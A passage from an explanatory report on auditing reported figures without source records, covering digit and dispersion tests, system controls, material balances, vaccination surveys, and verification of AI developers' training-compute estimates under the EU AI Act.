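An auditor may have no source records to trace because a clinic threw out its tally sheets or a company refuses to show its logs. In many electronic systems, a separate record never existed because staff typed each event straight into the database. GAO advises auditors in these cases to rely more on tests of the data and on system controls, which are the rules and software checks that govern how staff enter, change and keep data. Auditors can also predict the figure from other information, check whether the opening stock plus additions minus removals equals the closing stock, or measure the same thing again. If a third party knows the figure, an external confirmation may be better than any of these checks.

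### Looking for errors inside the data

An auditor who has only a database can still check whether its entries make sense. If a district has an electronic vaccination register but no paper records, for example, she can sort the register to find children recorded as getting the third dose twice, look for doses dated before the child's birth, and plot monthly totals to look for sudden jumps. She can also compare the number of entries with the district's own total, in case the district sent her an incomplete file.

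The results are only leads, and GAO notes that the data's owner may have a reasonable explanation for them. Two entries with the same surname, village and birth date could be one child entered twice or a pair of twins. A jump in the March figures could come from duplicate entries, a vaccination campaign or a new definition.

An impossible value, such as vaccination coverage above 100%, must involve an error, but the error may be in the population estimate rather than the count of doses. *Definition and use of "valid" district level vaccination coverage* examined district figures from 96 countries, and in 76 of them at least one district reported vaccinating more than 100% of its infants. *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India* ignored a reported rate of 120% in the state of Chhattisgarh and used a survey instead.

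Discarding impossible values can leave equally inaccurate ones. Suppose officials underestimate the number of infants by 20% in two districts. If clinics vaccinated 90% of infants in one district and 70% in the other, reported coverage will be 112.5% and 87.5%. Somebody will probably notice the first figure, but the second looks plausible. Invented entries can also go undetected. If a clerk gives an imaginary child a plausible name, a new number and dates in the right order, the entry will pass every test above.

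### Numbers that vary too little

Real counts vary by chance, and people who make up numbers often don't vary them enough. Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, looked for this lack of variation in reported Covid-19 deaths. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths a day, an average of 794.7.

If deaths occur independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Russia's variance should have been about 795, with a typical day differing from the average by about 28 deaths. The variance of Russia's daily counts was 10.6, a typical difference of about three deaths. Kobak simulated the week a million times, and only seven simulations had a lower variance than Russia's.

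Daily death counts normally vary more than the Poisson model predicts, because people infect each other and offices register fewer deaths at weekends, so the model is a lenient benchmark. In the same week, the United States reported an average of 1,657 deaths a day with a variance of more than 130,000.

Kobak then tested 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. With that many tests, some honest countries will have an oddly steady week by chance, so he counted a country only if it had at least 15 such weeks or four in a row. Seventeen countries met this standard for deaths, and three more did for cases. Of Russia's 85 regions, 82 also met it, but none of the 60 US health jurisdictions did. Nicaragua had been reporting exactly one death a week since the start of 2021.

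Kobak thinks officials most likely published different numbers from the ones they had. He also considers limited testing capacity, which could make a country report the same maximum every day. This is unlikely to explain the death counts, because the same countries were reporting far more cases. But officials may have spread deaths evenly over several days without changing the total, so the test can't show how many deaths are missing. Normal variation also doesn't show that a country's numbers are accurate. If doctors recognise only one Covid death in ten and the ministry honestly publishes what they report, the daily counts will still go up and down.

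Unusually smooth growth in a reported total can also suggest falsification. In *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data...*, Robertson, Hinde and Lavee (2019) examined the official number of voluntary organ donors, which rose from 34 in 2010 to 6,316 in 2018. The yearly totals fitted a simple quadratic curve almost exactly. They compared this fit with data from 50 other countries and concluded that officials had falsified the Chinese data.

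The curve alone is weaker evidence than Kobak's daily counts. It has only nine points, and hospitals working to a central quota could have matched a planned curve with real donors. A quota wouldn't explain the contradictory and implausible numbers that Robertson and colleagues also found in five provinces. Robertson worked for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation, so it would help if someone else repeated the analysis.

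### Digit tests and their false alarms

Some auditors check the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and its formula for the share beginning with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). It appears, for instance, in quantities that grow by a steady percentage. They have to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so they begin with 1 for much longer than with 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the first digits more evenly.

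*Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) applied Benford's law to Covid data from 185 countries and reported some evidence of manipulation in about a third of them, especially in death counts. The paper acknowledges that this interpretation assumes a departure from the law indicates manipulation. But honestly reported numbers can depart from it too. For example, a clinic that always gives between 40 and 70 doses a month will never honestly report a number beginning with 1. Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, called it "very doubtful" that the law can separate manipulated figures from honest ones.

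False alarms are a serious problem when most organisations are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clinics invent their figures, and a digit test flags 60 of them but also 20% of the 900 honest clinics. Of the 240 clinics flagged, 180 are honest. An auditor can use the results to decide which clinics to visit first, but it would be unfair to accuse a clinic because the test flagged it.

A Benford's law test can also miss large frauds. If a ministry adds 25% to every district's true total, the digits will fit the law as well as before, because numbers that follow it still do after being multiplied by 1.25.

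### Examining the controls

If the auditor can't check the entries against source records, she can ask how the organisation prevents and corrects mistakes. GAO divides system controls into three types. General controls apply to many systems at once, such as limits on who can log in. Application controls are part of a particular program, such as a rule that rejects dates in the future. User controls depend on people, such as a supervisor who reviews a weekly list of rejected entries.

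The auditor interviews the people who run the system and reads its documentation to learn, for example, whether it keeps an audit trail and whether anyone reviews a sample of entries. She should then check what she learns against the data. If the software is supposed to reject a second child with the same identification number, she can search for duplicate numbers. If she finds 300, either the rule doesn't work or staff can get around it.

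Good controls make some errors less likely, but they don't show that a figure is right, because software can't detect a false entry that looks plausible. Controls far from the event can be especially uninformative, as the ministries' record-keeping scores were in the Gavi audits.

A control can also work well but address the wrong risk. The DATA Act, a 2014 US law, required federal agencies to publish more detailed spending data. A senior official at each agency had to certify that its data were valid and reliable. The White House budget office told these officials to rely partly on a statement from the General Services Administration about the quality of data in two of the source systems. GAO's *DATA Act* (2017) found that the statement focused on the security of the data rather than their quality. It was also unclear whether the statement covered both contracts and financial assistance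 such as grants.

Securing a database against hackers doesn't ensure that the contract amounts in it are correct. GAO's finding shows that the statement was a poor reason to trust the amounts, but not that the amounts were wrong. The budget office knew about the problem and expected to fix it before the reporting deadline in May 2017, so GAO made no recommendation at the time.

### Predicting the figure from other data

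In an expectation test, the auditor works out what the figure should be and compares her prediction with the report. She does this in four steps:

1. Predict the figure from data that the reporting organisation didn't supply.
2. Decide how large a gap to tolerate.
3. Compare the prediction with the reported figure.
4. If the gap is too large, look for the reason and ask for evidence of it.

As with any test of the data, the auditor should set the largest acceptable difference between the reported and predicted figures before she sees the result, based on the error that would change the user's decision. She also has to consider how accurate the prediction is. If an error of 5% would matter but the prediction could easily be off by 30%, the test is of little use.

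The manager of the factory described earlier deleted three of 14 injuries from the log and reported 11. If the factory has 500 workers, and similar factories have about three injuries a year per 100 workers, the auditor would expect 15. Injuries vary by chance, so she investigates only if the report is more than eight below her prediction, which means fewer than seven injuries. A factory with a true average of 15 would have so few in less than 1% of years. The false report of 11 passes easily, but she would have investigated if the manager had reported four.

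The prediction may also share the fault the auditor is looking for. If the other factories intimidate injured workers too, the industry's average will be too low, and this factory's report will look normal.

During the pandemic, researchers did a large-scale check of reported Covid deaths by estimating excess deaths. They used earlier years to predict how many people would have died without the pandemic, and subtracted this from the number who did die. The result is a rough estimate of how many Covid deaths a country should have reported. According to Kobak, excess deaths in Algeria, Belarus, Egypt, Nicaragua, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan were more than 10 times the reported number by January 2022. In Russia, they were between 3.5 and 10 times the reported number.

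A government can report honestly and still have a large gap between excess and reported deaths, because doctors may not have had enough tests and some of the excess deaths had other causes, such as full hospitals. A large gap is more suspicious when the daily numbers are also too steady. Of the ten countries with the highest ratios of excess to reported deaths, the top eight had failed Kobak's test for overly steady numbers.

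Predictions can also be badly wrong. According to *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021), one research institute estimated that Japan's true Covid death toll was more than 10 times the official count. Its estimate was also up to five times higher than other researchers' calculations of excess deaths. An auditor who used only the institute's estimate would have suspected massive under-reporting, even though much of the gap could have come from error in the estimate.

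### Checking whether a stock adds up

Some things can't appear or disappear without a reason, and auditors can use this to check reports about them. Nuclear plants have to account for their uranium and plutonium in this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that nobody has diverted any to weapons. Over a given period, they calculate:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

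Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 103 kg:

100 + 40 − 35 − 103 = 2 kg

The plant should have 105 kg left, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. Whether this is alarming depends on how accurately the plant measures. If each of the four measurements has a standard error of 0.5 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of the missing amount is √(4 × 0.5²), or 1 kg. Its 95% confidence interval then runs from about zero to 4 kg. If nothing were missing, measurement error would produce a gap of 2 kg or more only about 2% of the time. The inspectors should look for the plutonium, but it may be stuck in the pipes or in a drum of waste, or one of the measurements may be wrong.

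Material can be missing even when the gap is small. If the inspectors investigate only gaps of 2 kg or more, a thief who takes 1 kg has an 84% chance of escaping notice that month. A thief who takes 0.5 kg every month is even harder to catch from the monthly results. Adding up the year's gaps helps, because January's closing stock is also February's opening stock, so any error in measuring it cancels out. That leaves the errors from 24 measurements of receipts and shipments and two of stock, with a combined standard error of about 2.5 kg. The 6 kg missing by December would stand out, but most of it would have been taken months earlier.

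In big plants, even good measurements can miss a large loss. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, it could lose 80 kg without anyone being sure. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

The balance also depends on accurate records. If the operator takes 2 kg and records a 35 kg shipment as 37 kg, the gap disappears. Inspectors can catch this by asking the plant that received the shipment how much arrived. If the operator never recorded receiving a delivery, he can divert all of it and the books will still balance.

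A balance test works for anything that people can count and can't easily create. The count of malaria drugs at the invented clinic was one example, and an inspector could run the same kind of test on a company's AI chips. The test is less useful for events such as injuries, which leave no stock to count.

### Measuring again with household surveys

The most direct substitute for missing records is to measure the same thing again. To check vaccination figures, researchers visit a random sample of homes, ask to see each child's vaccination card, and ask the parents about any child without one. This method doesn't require the clinic's records or the ministry's population estimate.

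Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used such surveys to check the figures behind Gavi's reward scheme, which paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported giving three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. Up to 2006, it had paid 51 countries:

| | Official reports | Survey estimate (uncertainty range) |
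|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million) |
| Payments | $290 million (actually paid) | $150 million ($115 to $184 million) |

The over-reporting varied by country. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, where Lim's team worked, reports in its summary of the same title that six countries overstated the increase fourfold, another 10 overstated it more than twofold, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, reported coverage was close to 100%, but surveys put it nearer to 50%.

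Gavi replied that household surveys tend to give lower coverage estimates, perhaps because mothers have to remember their children's vaccinations, and that there was no single gold standard. It had chosen official figures because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own systems. It also pointed out that the study hadn't found any misuse of the money. Still, Gavi suspended payments under the scheme while a group of experts reviewed the evidence.

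Bad memory could explain why surveys are lower than official figures. But Lim and colleagues also found that the difference grew when countries received the payments. Bad memory explains this less well, because mothers would have had to become more forgetful at about the same time. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also found that governments misreported to donors who rewarded vaccination, but they estimated a smaller effect. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, they put it at a 5% overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries.

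When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment grew by about 10 percentage points.

*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) compared official figures with 71 surveys of children from 2009 to 2013 to test whether coverage was overstated more for the rewarded vaccine than for others. Official coverage was higher than the survey estimates by a median of 27 percentage points for the third dose of the rewarded vaccine, but the gap was between 26 and 30 points for all five doses studied.

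This makes it harder to blame the whole gap on payments for one vaccine, but it doesn't refute Lim and colleagues. The children were born after the period that Lim's team studied, and a clinic that invents a child may well invent all of that child's doses. The study by Dolan and MacNeil counted only doses that appeared on a card, so a vaccinated child with a lost card counted as unvaccinated. The 27 points therefore aren't a measure of over-reporting. Because Dolan and MacNeil applied the same rule to every vaccine, the comparison between vaccines is more reliable than the size of the gap.

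Gavi's money still seems to have had an effect, despite the over-reporting. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with household surveys instead of official data, and estimated that Gavi's support raised coverage with this vaccine by about 8 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 14 points.

### How surveys go wrong

Surveys of the same country can disagree with each other by more than they disagree with the government. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists four surveys that estimated how many Nigerian children had received the third dose:

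| Year of estimate | Shown on a card | From parents' memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| 2009 | 25% | 43% | 68% |
| 2010 | 26% | 18% | 45% |
| 2012 | 22% | 16% | 38% |

Coverage is unlikely to have almost doubled in two years and then fallen by a third in one year. The share of children with a dose recorded on a card barely changed, so nearly all of the jump came from parents' recall or from how interviewers asked the question. An auditor who had only the 2009 survey could have accepted an inflated official figure as accurate.

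Vaccine cards are a risky alternative. For *Uncovering and investigating reasons for inaccuracies in vaccine card records* (2026), Bakare, Salako and colleagues asked caregivers in Kiyawa, in rural northern Nigeria, to check 4,258 cards. The caregivers called 10.4% of them inaccurate. Often a health worker had recorded a vaccine that the child hadn't received, in some cases because the clinic ran out after staff had filled in the cards. The caregivers could be wrong too, but a survey that copies these cards will repeat the clinic's mistakes.

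*A systematic review of the agreement of recall, home-based records, facility records...* (Dansereau, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared these and other evidence of vaccination across 27 articles. The median difference in coverage between parents' recall and vaccination cards was one percentage point, but in individual comparisons recall ranged from 43 points lower to 17 points higher. Coverage from cards was a median of 17 points higher than coverage from clinic records, although only two articles made that comparison. Blood tests can't reliably show whether a child was vaccinated, because a child can become immune from the disease or fail to respond to the vaccine.

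A survey can match the official coverage rate even when clinics have over-reported doses. Suppose clinics gave 100 doses in an area with 125 children, so true coverage is 80%. If the clinics report 120 doses and the ministry thinks there are 150 children, official coverage is also 80%, and a perfect survey will match it. The match supports the coverage rate but not the number of doses, which matters if a donor is paying for each one.

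### When weak checks add up

Several of these checks together can provide strong evidence, though none is very strong alone, as long as they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company inflated its figure. She has three checks, and each passes 80% of accurate figures and 40% of inflated ones. If the figure passes one check, the chance that it is inflated falls to 33%. If it passes all three and the checks' errors are independent, the chance falls to 11%, because an inflated figure would pass all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), compared with 51% for an accurate one.

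If the three checks always give the same result, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 33%.

For example, a company reports that it recycled 900 tonnes of waste last year. The auditor finds three estimates that support this:

- A consultant multiplied 90 truckloads by 10 tonnes each.
- A trade association divided €45,000 in recycling fees by the price of €50 a tonne.
- A researcher started from 450 tonnes of avoided carbon emissions and divided by half a tonne of emissions per tonne of waste.

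Three estimates of how much waste a company had recycled, based on truckloads, fees and emissions, all came to 900 tonnes. The company had really recycled 600 tonnes. All three estimates used the company's waste spreadsheet, in which a clerk had entered 30 truckloads twice. The spreadsheet calculated the fees and emissions from the number of truckloads, so the mistake raised all three estimates. Their agreement shows only that the spreadsheet's formulas were consistent, so together they give the auditor only one piece of evidence. The recycling plant's own weighing records would be a second piece, because the clerk's mistake couldn't have affected them.

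To find out whether estimates share an origin, the auditor should trace each one back to the person or instrument that counted something. She should also consider whether the people involved had the same motive or blind spot, since even separate records can contain the same errors. For example, a nurse who fills in both a register and a vaccination card can make the same mistake in both.

Most checks are only partly independent of each other. The formula for clinics in the same district shows roughly how much information they provide together. If the errors of three equally accurate estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them is only as good as averaging 1.5 independent estimates. Independence matters just as much when researchers use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are on neither.

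Running more checks also produces more false alarms. With the three independent checks above, an honest figure has a 49% chance of failing at least one. If a figure passes two and fails one, the chance that it is inflated is 43%, close to the auditor's estimate before she ran the checks. She should therefore report every check she ran, since reporting only some of the results can make an honest company look guilty or a guilty one look honest.

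GAO combined checks in this way when it used US Department of Education data on school closures. It reviewed the department's data system, searched news reports for closures missing from the data, and judged the data reliable enough for its purpose. The news reports could reveal a missing closure only if journalists had learned of it from a source other than the department's own list, such as students.

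## Training compute: comparing a developer's own estimates

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra safety duties. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training, when there is no model to test. But the developer makes the estimate itself, and a low one can spare it those duties. An auditor therefore has more reason to look for understatement than exaggeration, as with an employer's injury log.

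### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave this threshold in April 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year, so it could change.

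A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it, and include the information needed to demonstrate this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that the best time to notify is when the developer commits its chips to the run, up to two weeks before training starts. The compute figure is then a forecast, with no source records to check it against. An auditor can compare it with the developer's plans, but has to return after training to check how much compute was actually used.

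Developers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone. But apart from some exemptions for open-source models, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These cover the model's design, how and for how long the developer trained it, the computation used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can therefore question a developer that claims to be just under the threshold.

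Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). Developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois audit law both have a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California counts the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and other later changes. But developers don't have to send the state a compute figure. The threshold only determines which of them must publish safety information and report critical incidents, so if a developer decides its model is below it, an auditor may have no reported figure to check.

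### The records a developer keeps

Computing is so expensive that large developers have good commercial reasons to track their use of it. Four kinds of record are useful for checking a compute figure. They help establish quantities including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words it is trained on).

| Record | What it contains | What it helps establish |
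|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | The model's size, the tokens it reads at each step, the planned number of steps | Parameters and tokens |
| Job scheduler logs | Which chips each job used, and when it started and stopped | Chip-hours |
| Chip counters | How many instructions each chip carried out | Utilisation |
| Cloud bills | The type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Peak speed, and the most chip-hours the developer could have used |

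If the configuration file sets 16 million tokens per step and training took a million steps, the model processed 16 trillion tokens. The file shows only what the developer planned, so the auditor also needs the log that the training program wrote as it ran.

An auditor who is mainly worried about omissions should start with the source records, picking large jobs from the scheduler log and looking for each one in the developer's compute calculation. If the developer left out two months of fine-tuning, she will find a job with no matching entry, provided that the log is complete. She can test the log's completeness by checking whether the hours for all jobs, plus idle and repair time, add up to the cluster's total chip-hours. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, that total is 7.2 million in a 30-day month.

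Erben and colleagues say that logs for individual chips are unwieldy in large clusters, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time. This is practical, but an auditor can't trace an average back to source records without the logs. It would be better to accept the averages and let her see the full logs for a few days that she chooses at random.

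### Two ways to calculate the total

The parameter estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of text it read. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. That takes about four more operations per parameter: two to calculate how much the parameter contributed to the model's error, and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each token therefore costs about six operations per parameter:

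training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only that fraction. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, an auditor who counts them all will get a total ten times too high. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which becomes significant when passages are very long.

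The hardware estimate uses the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for large training runs, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and roughly double that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so an auditor who assumes the wrong number format could be off by a factor of two. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish.

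Experts disagree about which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, calls the parameter estimate more precise and often preferable in its *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate, partly because it reveals less about how the developer built the model. An auditor should ask for both estimates if she can.

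### Calculating both for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model for outsiders to make both estimates. Its technical paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the parameter estimate is:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, and the paper reports utilisation of 38 to 43%. At 40%, the hardware estimate is:

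(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher. The difference isn't a material error under the AI Act, because both estimates are around four times the threshold.

An auditor could still try to reconcile the two estimates. About 5% of the training used passages of around 131,000 tokens, while most of it used passages of about 8,000. When Erben and colleagues allowed for this and other details, they got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which accounts for a little under half of the difference. The rest would be explained if average utilisation over the whole run was 37% instead of 40%. Chips sitting idle after hardware failures could have lowered the average, but Erben and colleagues put the effect of failures in this run at only about 1%. The chip-hours may also include other work, such as fine-tuning. An auditor should be able to tell which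 explanation is right from Meta's scheduler logs, but without them the remainder is unexplained.

### When the two estimates are really one

The hardware estimate looks like an independent check on the parameter estimate, but it may not be. Developers usually work out utilisation from the number of tokens the model reads per second:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

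If the auditor puts the developer's calculated utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens per second × seconds, which is the parameter estimate again. If the developer halves the number of tokens it claims, the utilisation it calculates will also halve, and the two estimates will still agree. Their agreement would show only that the arithmetic is correct, as with the three recycling estimates that all came from one spreadsheet.

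The auditor can make the check more independent by taking utilisation from the chip counters or from what other developers have achieved with similar chips. Counter readings need adjusting for recalculation, because developers often save memory by discarding the forward pass's intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. If they recalculate everything, the chips do a second forward pass, and each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. The counters then give a total a third higher than the formula does, even if there is no mistake. They also can't separate two programs that share a chip, so the auditor needs the scheduler log to see whether anything else was running.

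### How far apart can honest estimates be?

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both estimates and compare them, which they call a concordance check. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, they found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. An earlier study, which had to guess some of the inputs, found differences of up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the developer isn't complying. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask for a more detailed justification.

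A factor of 10 is lenient for a developer that has its own logs. The Commission's guidelines let developers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the true total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, the lowest acceptable estimate is 10²⁵ (the truth is 30% above it) and the highest is 1.86 × 10²⁵ (the truth is 30% below it). If a developer's two estimates differ by more than a factor of about 1.9, at least one must be outside the Commission's margin, and it would be reasonable to ask the developer to reconcile them.

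Whether a gap matters also depends on how close the figure is to the threshold. Compare a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ with one that reports 10²⁴. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵:

| | Report of 9 × 10²⁴ | Report of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher the true total must be to reach the threshold | 11% | 10 times |
| Highest true total within the Commission's 30% margin | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
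| The other estimate, if it is twice as high | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

The developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ could be honest and its model could still be over the threshold. If its other estimate is 1.8 × 10²⁵, the auditor can't tell from the comparison which side of the threshold the model is on. She has to examine the inputs, starting with utilisation, which is usually the least certain.

Developers near the threshold can also choose whichever method gives the lower number. Erben and colleagues suggest removing this choice by using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a type of average that gives more weight to the lower value. The harmonic mean of 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which would put the model above the threshold. This average could still be wrong.

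The report of 10²⁴ is much easier to accept, because the model can be above the threshold only if the true total is more than ten times higher. In that case, the developer's two estimates would be very far apart if either used roughly correct inputs.

A developer can pass the check by falsifying both estimates consistently. Suppose it trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 12.6 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. Both methods give about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reports half the tokens and half the chip-hours, both give 9 × 10²⁴, and if it divides both figures by 18, both give 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator sees only what the developer discloses. They suggest adding a third estimate based on energy use. The developer would then have to falsify one more number, but this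 would help little if the developer also supplied that number.

The concordance check is therefore mostly useful for catching mistakes and careless lies. It also covers only the training runs that a developer declares.

### What counts as training?

Two people with identical logs can get different totals if they disagree about which computing to include. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, this mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because the main training run, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, made up 90 to 99% of the total. Developers now also use a lot of computing to generate training data, teach models to reason, and train models that help train other models.

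The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several listed exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum's rules are shorter and don't cover some of the hardest cases.

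Suppose a developer spends 23 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a new model, divided as follows:

| Use of the computing | FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8 × 10²⁴ | Count | Count |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | 3 × 10²⁴ | No stated rule | Count |
| Branches it later discarded | 6 × 10²⁴ | Leave out | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them |
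| Recomputation to save memory | 2 × 10²⁴ | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | 4 × 10²⁴ | No stated rule | Leave out |

Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A developer that followed the Forum's brief and left out everything the brief doesn't mention would report 8 × 10²⁴. Counting everything would give 2.3 × 10²⁵. All three totals are based on accurate records and measurements.

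**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for training. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. Erben and colleagues would not count the computing used to generate data that the developer could reuse for other models. They compare such data with text written by people, which takes no computing to produce, and they want a company that makes its own data to be treated the same as one that buys the same data. They also point to a public dataset made with 17 models, many of whose developers hadn't disclosed how much computing they used.

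These are good practical objections, but the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's rule also has an awkward boundary, because it includes rejected samples but excludes failed experiments in generating data. A developer that threw away a large batch of samples has a motive to call it a failed experiment, and the auditor would have to read the researchers' notes to judge whether it was.

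**Discarded branches** are versions of a model that the developer trained and then abandoned. The Forum leaves them out because the final model doesn't directly include what they learned. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to measure how capable a model is, since two identical models are equally dangerous even if one developer abandoned more versions along the way.

The exclusion can cover a lot of computing, though. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that companies use most of their research computing for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A developer could also copy some of a branch's parameters into the final model and still describe the branch as discarded. The Commission's guidelines would require it to count the computing that produced those parameters. To check this, the auditor needs records of the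 branches the developer left out as well as the ones it counted.

Recomputation causes less disagreement. The Forum and the Commission both exclude it, because it repeats calculations to save memory and adds nothing to what the model learns. Errors come mainly from taking utilisation from the chip counters without subtracting recomputation.

**Distillation** means training a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Otherwise, a developer that used another company's model might have to count compute it knows nothing about, and the teacher's compute would be counted again for every student. But a student can gain much of the teacher's ability without using as much compute. If a developer trains a teacher well above the threshold, keeps it private and releases only the student, the student's reported compute may be a poor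 guide to what it can do.

If a developer merges three models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission counts all the computing behind the combined parameters, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When the models become parts of a single larger one, Erben and colleagues would normally count only the part that took the most computing to train, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that joining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already had. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computing, but they have seen no evidence that they do.

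The Commission's 30% margin covers uncertainty in estimating an amount, for instance when a developer has to report before training is finished. It doesn't cover the choice of what to include, so it doesn't settle any of these disputes. The Forum has a narrower allowance for calculation shortcuts, which must together change the total by less than 5%. In the example above, a developer that wrongly left out the synthetic data would report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's total is about 38% higher, so the report would be outside the margin. But if the synthetic data had taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁴, the correct total would be only 25% higher, and the developer could break the counting rules and still report a number within the margin.

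The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A list of every large use of computing, including those the developer didn't count, would be more useful to an auditor than the total alone. She could recalculate the total under whichever rules apply, much as she can recount malaria cases under an old and a new definition. She could also check jobs in the scheduler log against the list and ask about any that are missing from it.

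### Asking the cloud provider

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider records how many it used, of what type and for how long, for billing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose checking developers' compute reports against these records, which they consider very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Erben and colleagues also describe this as one option for regulators, without recommending any particular system of checks. Heim worked on both studies, so they aren't independent.

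A provider's bill can show that a developer didn't have enough computing to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. One H100 running at full speed with 16-bit numbers does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching the threshold would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. Real training runs need more, because none comes close to full speed. If a developer had only one provider and rented a million H100 hours, it can't have trained a model above the threshold, since even with 8-bit numbers it would need at least 1.4 million.

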